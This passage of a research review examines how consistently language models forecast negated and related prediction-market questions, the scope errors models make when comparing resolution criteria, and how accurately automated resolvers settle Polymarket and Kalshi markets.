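In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to one-sentence questions and their simple negations. The models that Paleka and colleagues tested a year later also failed often. The table compares their failure rates on opposites and on paraphrases.

| Forecaster | Questions | Failed on opposites | Failed on paraphrases |
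|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Based on news articles | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | Generated, resolving by or in 2028 | 49% | 37% |
| o1-mini | Based on news articles | 52% | 53% |
| o1-mini | From Metaculus and Manifold | 58% | 56% |

The columns are comparable because the paraphrase formula is the negation formula with b replaced by 1 − b. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o failed noticeably more often on opposites than on paraphrases, which suggests that reversing the question caused additional errors, although bad pairs could also explain some of the gap. o1-mini did about equally badly on both. Its forecasts seem to have been generally unstable, so its 58% isn't good evidence of a specific problem with negation.

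People evidently make polarity errors too, since there was one in the prompt. The models that wrote out their reasoning, including o1-mini, received an instruction that if it is "unlikely the question resolves NO, the probability should be small". This is backwards, because a question that is unlikely to resolve NO is likely to resolve YES. The models probably understood what was meant, and whether the error affected the results is unknown.

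A forecaster can pass every negation check without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to every question. On the questions from Metaculus and Manifold, forecasters with worse negation scores tended to have worse Brier scores (correlation 0.60). On the news questions the correlation was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to use opposites to improve forecasts. They combined GPT-4o mini's forecast for each question with the one implied by its forecast for the opposite, and repeated the process up to four times with further negations. Failures on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. The same procedure with paraphrases improved the score to 0.175. The forecasts for the negated questions were probably less accurate, either because the model misread some of them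 or because some weren't exact opposites.

### Opposites without a question writer

One way to avoid bad pairs is to use events whose relations are known in advance. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which gives 14 events, or seven pairs of exact opposites. For example, one question asks whether the return will fall in the lowest range, and its opposite asks whether it won't. The models received the previous 60 daily returns and, in the main test, answered each question in a separate session.

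Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In their measure, bets don't move the prices, so the numbers aren't comparable with V. For a single pair of opposites, the profit is half the difference between the sum of the forecasts and 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would score 0.05.

The lowest average score was 0.0021, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The highest was 0.1994, for Mistral Small 3.2. More recent models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in between. These scores cover all the relations among the 14 events, and there is no separate score for negation. But the score for the whole set can't be lower than the score for any pair in it. On average, the sum of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for an event and its opposite therefore missed 100% by at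 most about 0.4 percentage points. The same calculation for Mistral Small 3.2 gives an upper limit of about 40 points, which is too high to show how well it handles negation, because its incoherence could have come from other relations.

So at least one model was almost perfectly consistent on simple negations. But this was an easier test of language than a typical forecasting question, because the questions used a fixed wording, had no lengthy criteria, and included numbers from which the model could estimate the answer.

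Coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when one prompt contained both an event and its opposite, and almost perfectly coherent when a prompt contained all 14 events. A model that receives both questions together can make its answers sum to 100%, so a consistency check needs to use separate prompts.

Adding irrelevant remarks instead made the forecasts less coherent, sometimes by a factor of about ten. One of the most harmful remarks was a note from the user saying their gut feeling was around 70%. If the same note accompanies a question and its opposite, it may pull both forecasts towards 70%, and their total towards 140%. This could also happen with ordinary forecasting questions if the background section leans one way and the system attaches it unchanged to both versions.

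As with paraphrases, a model that gives inconsistent forecasts for two questions might still recognise how they are related if it saw them together. Neither study measures how often a judge errs when it has to choose between "opposite", "competing" and "equivalent".

### Positive and negative links between markets

In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, a later version of *Semantic Trading*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2026) grouped Kalshi markets by topic and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the questions and main resolution rules for up to ten markets at a time. The model picked out related pairs and judged whether the two markets in each pair would probably resolve the same way (a positive link) or differently (a negative link). Across eight monthly sets of markets from February to September 2026, the system produced 4,901 positive and 766 negative links.

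The signs are much less specific than the relations in a strict comparison of YES-regions. A positive link can mean that the questions are equivalent, that one is a subset of the other, or that they merely tend to go together. For example, the system positively linked Trump's removal from office after impeachment to his leaving office early, and the first is a subset of the second. A negative link can connect exact opposites, rivals, or events that make each other less likely. It will rarely connect the most obvious rivals, candidates in the same election, because they usually share an event on Kalshi and the system only links markets listed under different events.

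Capponi and colleagues tested the links by checking whether prices moved together as predicted. They compared each linked pair with similar but unlinked markets on the same topic. The correlation between three-hour price changes was 0.071 higher in the predicted direction for linked pairs, excluding the first week of each month. Only 301 links had enough trading data for this comparison.

The signs of the links contributed little to the advantage. When the researchers treated every link as positive, the advantage fell slightly, to 0.059, but with a rank correlation it rose from 0.073 to 0.078. If few of the 301 links were negative, the test could hardly have detected wrong signs. The evidence for the links as a whole is also tentative, because no result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 1,344 combinations of settings they tried.

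Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that two questions are opposites. The prices of "Will the central bank cut its rate by 30 June?" and "Will inflation exceed 4% in June?" might move in opposite directions for months, yet both could resolve YES. Conversely, two candidates' prices can fall together although only one of them can win. If three candidates trade at 50, 40 and 10 cents and the third does well in a debate, the prices might change to 45, 35 and 20 cents.

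The prices of exact opposites should sum to about $1, so when one rises, the other should fall by about the same amount. If both trade often enough, their correlation should be close to −1. Among the linked pairs, the average correlation in the predicted direction was only 0.045. Infrequent trading lowers this figure, but a value this small still suggests that most of the links are loose associations. Capponi and colleagues themselves distinguish their price test from the logical validity of a link.

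They preferred prices to the final outcomes that *Semantic Trading* used, because a single pair of outcomes is weak evidence about whether two questions are associated. Outcomes also can't confirm that two questions are opposites. For example, questions about whether each of two rivals will win resolve differently if either rival wins. The outcomes show that the questions weren't opposites only if someone else wins, because both then resolve to "no".

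The researchers also discarded some direct evidence of polarity errors. They dropped any pair that the model had linked both positively and negatively. At least one of the two signs must have been wrong, and this can be detected without a price, an outcome or a human label. The paper doesn't report how many pairs they dropped for this reason.

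## Which differences of deadline, source or definition do models overlook?

The details that cause scope errors, such as deadlines, sources and exceptions, often appear only in the resolution criteria. Real markets contain examples of each kind.

### Deadlines and time zones

In early 2026, Polymarket had several markets on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. The data site Struct reproduces the rules of two of them, *khamenei out as supreme leader of iran by january 31* and *khamenei out as supreme leader of iran by february 28*. The rules differ only in the deadline, which is 11:59 PM US Eastern Time on the date in the title. US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February, too late for the January question but in time for the February one.

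The January question may not strictly be a subset of the February one, even though its deadline is earlier. Both count a removal "for any length of time", but only if it happens after the market's creation. If rivals detained Khamenei for a day after the January market opened but before the February one did, only the January question would resolve YES.

Two questions with the same deadline date can also resolve differently if they use different time zones. When it is 11:59 PM on 28 February in New York, it is 8:29 AM on 1 March in Tehran. If Khamenei had lost power at dawn on 1 March in Tehran, the February question, which used New York time, would have resolved YES, while the same question with a deadline in Tehran time would have resolved NO. As of 3 March, Polymarket had still not paid out on the February market because traders disputed the timeline of the attack, according to Bloomberg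 Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

Deadlines can also look different but be practically the same. Kalshi's question was whether Khamenei would be out "before March 1", which is only a minute later than Polymarket's deadline if both use Eastern Time. Time zone abbreviations can make a deadline ambiguous. New York is on daylight time in July, so a July deadline of "11:59 PM EST" is strictly 12:59 AM the next day in New York, although the question's author probably didn't mean that.

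*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested small models on 500 realistic problems involving time zones, clock changes and the international date line. GPT-5-nano got 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%, while four open models scored between 10% and 28%. Badly formatted answers account for at most 4.4 percentage points of GPT-5-nano's 26.8% error rate, so most of its errors were about time. But the problems were deliberately tricky, and the models could output at most 128 tokens. A stronger model with a higher token limit would probably do much better on an ordinary deadline.

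Comparing two periods seems to be harder for models than finding a date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models from the GPT-4o generation did best with conditions like "in 2025". They struggled when they had to use both the start and end of a period to decide whether it contained or overlapped another, as the two Khamenei questions require. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers when the same time was expressed in different ways.

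In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models recognised that an earlier court case can't overrule a later one, but made errors about time when they had to analyse complex legal relationships. A model that can easily say which of two deadlines is later might therefore still overlook the difference when asked whether two long questions are the same.

### Thresholds

Gebele and Matthes illustrate a subset with the questions of whether Donald Trump would be elected president in 2024 and whether he would receive at least 300 Electoral College votes. A candidate needs 270 to win, so if Trump had won with 290, the first question would have resolved YES and the second NO. He won 312, so both resolved YES.

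Whether two thresholds are equivalent can depend on the quantity being measured. "At least 300 votes" and "more than 299 votes" are equivalent because votes are whole numbers. A winning margin of "at least 4%" is different from one of "more than 3%", because the margin can be 3.5%. If a statistics office publishes inflation to one decimal place, "above 3%" and "at least 3.1%" are equivalent for the published figure but not for the unrounded one.

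Models compare quantities with heuristics specific to particular numbers and units, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). A judge that correctly distinguishes a rate cut of 0.25 percentage points from one of 0.5 points may therefore do worse when one question uses basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). An auditor would have to test pairs of questions that use the same unit and pairs that use different units.

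### Places

Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature uses the Central Park weather station, while Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. If Central Park reaches 51°F and LaGuardia only 50°F, a question about whether New York will get above 50°F resolves YES using Central Park's reading and NO using LaGuardia's.

The stations often record different temperatures. But if the markets use temperature ranges two degrees wide, for example, readings one degree apart will fall into the same range about half the time, so a few days' results might not reveal the difference.

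Gebele and Matthes's matching system and its human checker both called the markets equivalent, but the two stations measure different things, so the markets are different questions. The mistake is easy to make because both stations are sensible places to measure New York's temperature.

### Sources of record

In the 2024 presidential markets, Polymarket resolved its question based on the media networks' calls, while Kalshi used the inauguration, more than two months later. Two smaller platforms, Limitless and Myriad, differed from each other in the same way. If the networks had called the race for Trump and he had died before taking office, Polymarket's question would have resolved YES and Kalshi's NO.

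Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's question as a subset of Polymarket's, so they describe buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi as a way to guarantee a payout of at least $1. The table shows what the two contracts would pay.

| What happens | Polymarket YES | Kalshi NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks call the race for Trump, who takes office | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Networks call the race for Trump, who never takes office | $1 | $1 | $2 |
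| Networks call the race for Harris, who takes office | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Networks call the race for Harris, but Trump takes office | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The guarantee fails in the last row because Kalshi's question isn't strictly a subset. The outcome in that row is so unlikely that a trader might sensibly ignore it, and a matching system instructed to consider only realistic scenarios might label the questions equivalent. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. The difference hardly matters for comparing forecasts made before the election, but a system that used Polymarket's answer to resolve Kalshi's question in November would record a result before Kalshi's criteria had been met.

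Prices don't reliably reveal such differences. Before the networks' call, the price gap between the platforms averaged about 3 cents and at times stayed as high as 7 cents. The combination in the table is profitable only if YES costs less on Polymarket than on Kalshi. The rules should normally make YES cost more on Polymarket, because its contract also pays if the declared winner never takes office. When YES cost less there, something other than the difference in rules must have kept the prices apart.

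### Definitions

Before the February 2026 Super Bowl, traders on both platforms bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the halftime show. She appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's set, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket counted her live appearance as a performance and resolved its market YES, according to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe.

Kalshi's rules defined the word more narrowly, excluding "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". If a guest clearly danced without singing, the question would therefore resolve YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi. But Kalshi decided it was unclear whether Cardi B had sung, so it used a rule that gives it discretion in ambiguous cases and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO.

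A trader who thought the questions were equivalent and bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would have received 26 cents instead of the expected $1. The opposite combination would have paid $1.74. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) compares Kalshi's payments to refunds, but traders received the same amount per contract whatever they had paid. Kalshi's question has neither a YES nor a NO answer, so a forecasting benchmark should treat it as annulled instead of copying Polymarket's YES.

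### Exceptions

Kalshi also had a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under the rules shown on Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?*, Kalshi would settle at the last traded price before his death if he left office solely because he died. Among other differences, Polymarket's rules didn't mention death but counted him as removed if he "otherwise loses his position".

| What happens before the deadline | Kalshi | Polymarket |
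|---|---|---|
| Khamenei resigns and leaves at once | YES | YES |
| Khamenei dies in office | Last traded price before his death | YES |
| Khamenei announces that he will leave in six months | YES | Probably NO |
| Rivals detain Khamenei for a day, then he returns to power | Probably NO | YES |

After the strikes, the case in the second row happened. Polymarket's markets settled YES on Khamenei's death, as O'Boyle reports in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (2026). Kalshi first said it would use the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death, then the last price before the death itself. It finally used the price before the strikes began and reimbursed people who had bought later. The pre-strike price implied a chance of just under 2% that Khamenei would be out before March, so a YES contract with that deadline was worth about 2 cents on Kalshi and $1 on Polymarket.

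A matching system could easily have merged these markets by treating the clause as unimportant. Under the validation prompt in Gebele and Matthes, a model should treat two markets as equivalent when only one explains how it handles an edge case, unless the omission makes a realistic difference to the result. Khamenei was 86 and had ruled since 1989, so death was one of the most realistic ways for him to leave office, and a careful model should have rejected the match.

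Tests on legal texts suggest that models sometimes lose exceptions. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn 2,290 legal provisions and company policies into diagrams showing which rule applies when, with each part linked to the exact words that support it. On passages with exceptions, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 55% to 64% of the exceptions. The models also had trouble attaching exceptions to the right rules. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 out of 1 on attachment for passages without exceptions, 0.18 for those with one level of exceptions and 0.07 for those whose exceptions had their own exceptions. The low score without exceptions shows how strict the test was, so the drop is more informative than the scores.

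Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested nested exceptions in a simpler way, with yes-or-no decisions under an invented law for spacecraft crews:

1. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
3. The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in all cases.

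In March 2026, GPT-5.4 decided all 68 cases correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 right. Opus rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence every time, apparently because it treated the last exemption as if it depended on age. Ten more attempts at each of its seven failed cases were all wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped. A prompt meant to fix this reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals. A month later, the model under the same name made only one error in the 68 cases. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a rule-based alternative, but their results still show that an audit of a judge needs to record the date as well as the model name.

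The exception in Kalshi's Khamenei market was much simpler than this, so a strong model given the full rules would probably have understood it. Noticing that the exception matters is a separate task. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tested whether models could find inconsistencies planted in contracts, which is closer to comparing two sets of criteria. It found significant gaps in their ability to detect and explain subtle inconsistencies.

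### Rules that change

A correct verdict can also go out of date if a question's rules are clarified after the comparison. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examined 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,549 official clarifications to their rules, or fewer than one per hundred questions. A clarification can be linked to more than one request for an answer, and in 83% of these links it came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications are probably more common on disputed questions, where a match is most likely to matter. A system that stores its matches should also store the versions of the rules it compared and repeat the comparison if either question's rules change.

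### Do people do better?

People overlook scope too, as the temperature markets show. WYSU's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) reports that Kalshi's traders were furious about the Khamenei settlement, and that one complained about a "fine-print 'death carveout'". They had money at stake and could have read the rules, yet they evidently expected a different result. Angry traders aren't a representative sample, though, and some may have known the rule and disliked it.

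Careful experts do much better than the models. For the legal provisions, Chen and colleagues had people with legal training correct a model's draft diagrams. In one check, 120 of 200 drafts needed structural changes. When people produced 100 diagrams from scratch, they scored 0.97 for attachment against the final reference answers, while the three leading models scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on the main test. The samples differed, and people with similar training had settled the reference answers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

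Even these experts, working separately, attached the exceptions in the same way only 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% after they discussed and settled their differences. None of these studies had people and current models judge the same pairs of full resolution criteria, so it isn't clear which would make fewer scope errors on forecasting questions.

### When a question is too vague to compare

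Reading more carefully can't settle every disagreement. A better recording might show whether Cardi B sang, but whether mouthing lyrics while dancing counts as performing depends on what "performing" means. The 2025 dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit was also about the meaning of a word.

A vague word can make it unclear how two questions are related. For example, one question might use Kalshi's definition of "perform" while another leaves the word undefined. The two may be equivalent if performing in the second question requires singing or playing an instrument, but the first is a subset of the second if dancing is enough. A judge that gives either verdict is assuming a definition that the second question doesn't provide.

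*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in court. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. Using a model this way assumes there is one correct answer and the model can supply it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models' interpretations with people's on 138 items based on real insurance contracts, and treats ordinary meaning as varied and partly subjective. For words like "landscaping", the spread of people's answers is more informative than a single label.

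Two vague questions can still have a clear relation, as long as it stays the same under every reasonable reading. For example, "Will the bank signal a softer policy by 30 June?" is a subset of the same question with a September deadline, provided both use "signal" and "softer" in the same sense. Two word-for-word identical questions are likewise equivalent, although two resolvers might interpret the wording differently and give different answers.

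A judge therefore needs to be able to answer "unclear", and ideally to say which word makes the answer unclear. Chen and colleagues allow this for legal texts. They marked 198 passages as ambiguous, let models flag ambiguity themselves, and provided alternative correct answers for important cases. They report that 8.6% of passages are ambiguous, but they divided by the 2,290 provisions; dividing by all 5,543 passages gives 3.6%. The legal texts were selected partly for their exceptions, so the share among forecasting questions could be quite different.

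## How often do automated resolvers give the wrong answer?

A resolver has to find out what happened and then judge whether the facts entail YES or NO under the resolution criteria. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled at the second step because people disagreed about what the criteria required. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the criteria required a "permanent" peace and that the agreement reached was an interim one.

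Searching again may help a resolver that missed a crucial report, but not one that has the right report and makes a kind of false merge by answering a similar question instead, such as whether there was any agreement at all.

NO is often harder to establish than YES. One reliable report is enough to show that a bank cut its rate, but showing that it didn't requires evidence about the whole period the question covers. Finding no reports of a cut supports NO only if newspapers would have reported one.

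### Four errors in 100 questions

In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 generated questions with three web-searching agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. Two agents had the same prompt and the third had a different one. When the three disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer.

The three agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. On 70 of these, the two agents with identical prompts gave different answers, so different prompts can't explain most of the disagreements. Opus's answer matched the Gemini majority 74% of the time.

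To measure the system's accuracy, Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster carefully resolve a random sample of 100 questions. The system made four errors: a YES that should have been NO, a NO that should have been YES, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. The true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 10%. For comparison, a resolver that answered NO to everything would have been right about 70% of the time.

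The system was much worse at recognising questions that needed annulment. The expert annulled three of the 100 sampled questions, but the system annulled only one of those three. It annulled five questions in the full set, all on Opus's verdict. Two missed annulments among the 99 sampled questions it answered would correspond to about 30 in the full set, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

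Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini, which they say tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allow the source. Their prompt may have contributed. The version in the paper asks for "True" or "False", and an agent that finds a question needs annulment can report this only in a separate field for weaknesses in its argument. Gemini may have found problems with a question and still answered it. The researchers sometimes modified the prompt slightly, so Opus may have had different instructions.

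### A sanctions list and a grants page

One question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its list under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong. Bosse and colleagues explain that finding no search results doesn't show that nothing happened, because the press may not report additions to the list. A resolver would have to query OFAC's database directly, and most agents struggle with search forms. They also have trouble with pages that load data only after a click and with finding specific values in long PDFs.

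Another question, which required evidence from the right dates, asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its awards pages during the same period. Gemini answered from the current website after finding a "last updated" date within the period. Depending on the prompt, Opus either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the pages from those weeks.

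Gemini's approach was somewhat reasonable, because a page unchanged since December still shows what it showed then. But an update date may cover only part of a page, and it doesn't show what the page contained earlier in the period. Bosse and colleagues don't report whether Gemini's answer was wrong, so this is an example of weak evidence, not a confirmed error.

### Does the system produce fewer bad questions than Metaculus?

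Bosse and colleagues say their estimated annulment rate of 3.9% compares favourably with the historical 8% at Metaculus. Their estimate comes from only three annulments in the expert's sample, and its plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4% just includes the Metaculus figure. If the true rate were 8%, a random sample of 100 would contain three or fewer annulments about 4% of the time, so the sample suggests a lower rate but doesn't establish it.

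The comparison has other problems. The paper gives no source or time period for the 8%. Metaculus questions can stay open for years, while the generated questions covered less than three months, which left less time for a source to close or for events to expose a gap in the criteria. One outside expert decided which questions in the sample to annul, whereas Metaculus makes its own decisions.

Outside forecasters also reviewed 149 of the generated questions before the answers were known and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. This is consistent with the lower annulment rate, because a badly worded question can still have a clear answer if the flaw turns out not to matter. But the rejections make the claim of better quality than Metaculus look premature.

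### Results on prediction markets

Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, published an earlier test in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025). GPT-4o resolved 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. It got 89.3% right overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of sports questions in the test.

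Official sources publish sports results in a standard form, but nobody routinely publishes whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, so the resolver has to find and count the tweets. The model also had trouble telling which of two announcements came first. Vass and colleagues report that adding explicit dates to the questions improved accuracy, but they don't say by how much.

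The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 89.3% with 98.2% for answers that people submit through UMA, the system Polymarket uses to resolve most of its markets. On UMA, a person proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it. People can choose questions they are sure about and wait for clear evidence, while GPT-4o had to answer all 1,660 questions. UMA reports that 98% of proposals go undisputed. If the survey counts undisputed answers as correct, the 98.2% measures how often answers are accepted rather than how often they are right.

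UMA has also built its own resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that the bot is about 78% accurate across all markets, or about 95% accurate when early and ambiguous cases are excluded. The higher figure leaves out many of the cases in which a resolver most needs good judgment.

The bot can answer "Too Early" and try again later, which the FutureSearch prompt doesn't allow. It also has a check that rejects an answer if market prices imply at least an 85% chance of the opposite (UMA, 2025). This check is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark that compares forecasters with the market, because the traders' prices would help decide the correct answers.

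### Three models, the same mistakes

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tests whether having several models vote reduces errors, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three received the same sources, up to ten from a single search.

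Individually, the models answered between 81.2% and 82.4% of questions correctly, while always answering NO would have scored 59%. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence scored 83.43%, only 12 more correct answers than the best single model. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant, but the paper's significance tests don't compare the vote with that model.

The 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets. Kota explains that some markets have several outcomes, each of which became a separate question. But the counts imply that 486 markets appear exactly twice, which would be odd if they had varying numbers of outcomes. Some of the repeats may be plain duplicates. Counting each market once lowers the score to 81.9%.

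Voting helped so little because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors, which would be 0 if their errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical, ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 91% of the questions, and all three models would have been wrong on about seven questions instead of 114.

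Kota suggests that models have the same blind spots because their training data overlaps. Another likely cause is that all three models used the same sources, so if the search missed the one article that mattered, none of them had it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so voting might help more if each model did its own research.

### What went wrong

Kota describes four types of error that occurred without any discussion between the models. The correct answer to each question in the table is YES, but all three models answered NO.

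| Kota's label | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Will Glen Powell host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season? | The sources listed other hosts but didn't mention him |
| Temporal reasoning error | Will the S&P 500 be above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026? | The sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024 |
| Hallucination | Will "Star" appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*? | One model looked for a performer called Star, although the criteria were about words in the lyrics. The others said the word was missing |
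| Shared bias | Will the first budget reconciliation bill to become law cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion? | The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion but didn't confirm that a bill had become law |

The model that looked for a performer called Star most clearly answered a similar question instead of the one asked. In the Glen Powell and S&P 500 examples, the models lacked the evidence they needed.

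Kota blames the Medicaid error on a shared tendency to misread evidence, but this is debatable. The criteria required a bill to become law, and the models were right that the sources didn't show that one had. But they were wrong to treat the lack of proof for YES as evidence for NO, which the sources didn't entail either.

The prompt required the models to answer YES or NO and to use their "best judgment" if the evidence was ambiguous. They might have avoided three of the four errors if they could have answered "not enough evidence", and Kota recommends adding such an option. The paper doesn't count the errors of each type, so it can't show whether poor searches or misread questions caused more of them.

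### Did discussion make the models worse?

Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and then answer again. Only 76.11% of the final answers were correct, which Kota attributes to models changing correct answers after reading the reasoning of models that were confident but wrong.

The paper's figures don't support this explanation for most of the drop. The models changed their answers only 88 times. 45 of these changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 43 did the reverse, for a net loss of two correct answers among more than 3,500.

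The models must therefore have been doing badly before they read each other's reasoning. The OpenAI model finished at 74.35% after losing a net ten correct answers in the discussion, so it must have started at about 75.2%. It got 82.34% working alone in the other experiment. Kota describes the two procedures as identical before the discussion, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt. The experiment shows that discussion didn't help, but it isn't good evidence that discussion does serious harm.

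### Which questions should people check?

When models disagree, a system can pass the question to a person. The table uses Kota's results for a simple majority vote to show how well this would work. "High confidence" means the models' average stated confidence was in the upper half (about 0.91 or higher).

| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
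| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Disagreement is a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 58% of the split questions. But if people checked only those 211 questions, they would miss 114 of the 203 errors. If they also checked the unanimous answers with lower confidence, only 12 errors would remain, but they would have to resolve 626 questions, more than half the total. Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully by hand. At that rate, 626 questions would take about 136 hours.

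The 97.87% may not carry over to other questions. Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, and newer models may report their confidence differently. Another set could also have a smaller share of easy questions. The weighted vote got 92.9% of the sports questions right but only 58.0% of those about companies.

The FutureSearch system has the same weakness, since it never sent Opus the 1,368 questions on which the three Gemini agents agreed. Bosse and colleagues don't report whether the four errors in their sample came from split or unanimous answers, so we can't tell how much the tiebreaker helped. To find errors that all the models share, people also need to check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

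### Agreement with a vote

If someone challenges a proposed answer on UMA, the dispute can go to a vote among people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether models reach the same answers on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model searched the web and answered each question three times, and the study compared its majority answer with the final resolution.

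DeepSeek V3.1 matched the market's resolution 89.58% of the time, Qwen Max 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.03% and GPT-4o 78.38%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets, but a repeated answer can still be wrong.

These markets may have been easier to resolve than they sound. UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early, not because people disagree about what happened. A model that searches just before the final decision may therefore find the result of an event that hadn't finished when the dispute began. Some of the markets may never have gone to a vote, because the typical history that Wen and colleagues give ends with a second proposal and a resolution. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the decision, but this is less reliable than filtering the search results. They also don't report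 how often the markets resolved NO, so it isn't clear how well a model could have done by always answering NO.

The market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025 shows a more basic problem with this measure. More than $200 million in trading depended on what counted as a suit. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it didn't count without a tie or matching pieces. People proposed both YES and NO, others challenged both, and the vote settled on NO.

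Wen and colleagues treat the final resolution as the correct answer. By that standard, a model that answers YES to the suit question is wrong because the question resolved NO, although reasonable people looking at the same photographs could have given either answer. A model that said the criteria don't determine an answer would also be marked wrong, even though that may be the best verdict.

The voters' incentives make agreement even harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their cryptocurrency. This gives them a financial reason to vote the way they expect others to vote. Some voters also held positions in the markets they were deciding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis described by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. A lawsuit reported by Vigna (2026)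 in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* alleges that the process is open to manipulation.

In another case, the vote seems to have been clearly wrong. A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the US before April 2025. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the contract resolved YES without any evidence of a deal, after one holder with more than a quarter of the voting power forced the result. Gensyn promotes AI resolvers as an alternative to such votes, so it has an interest in reporting their failures. If its account is right, a model that correctly answered NO would be marked wrong.

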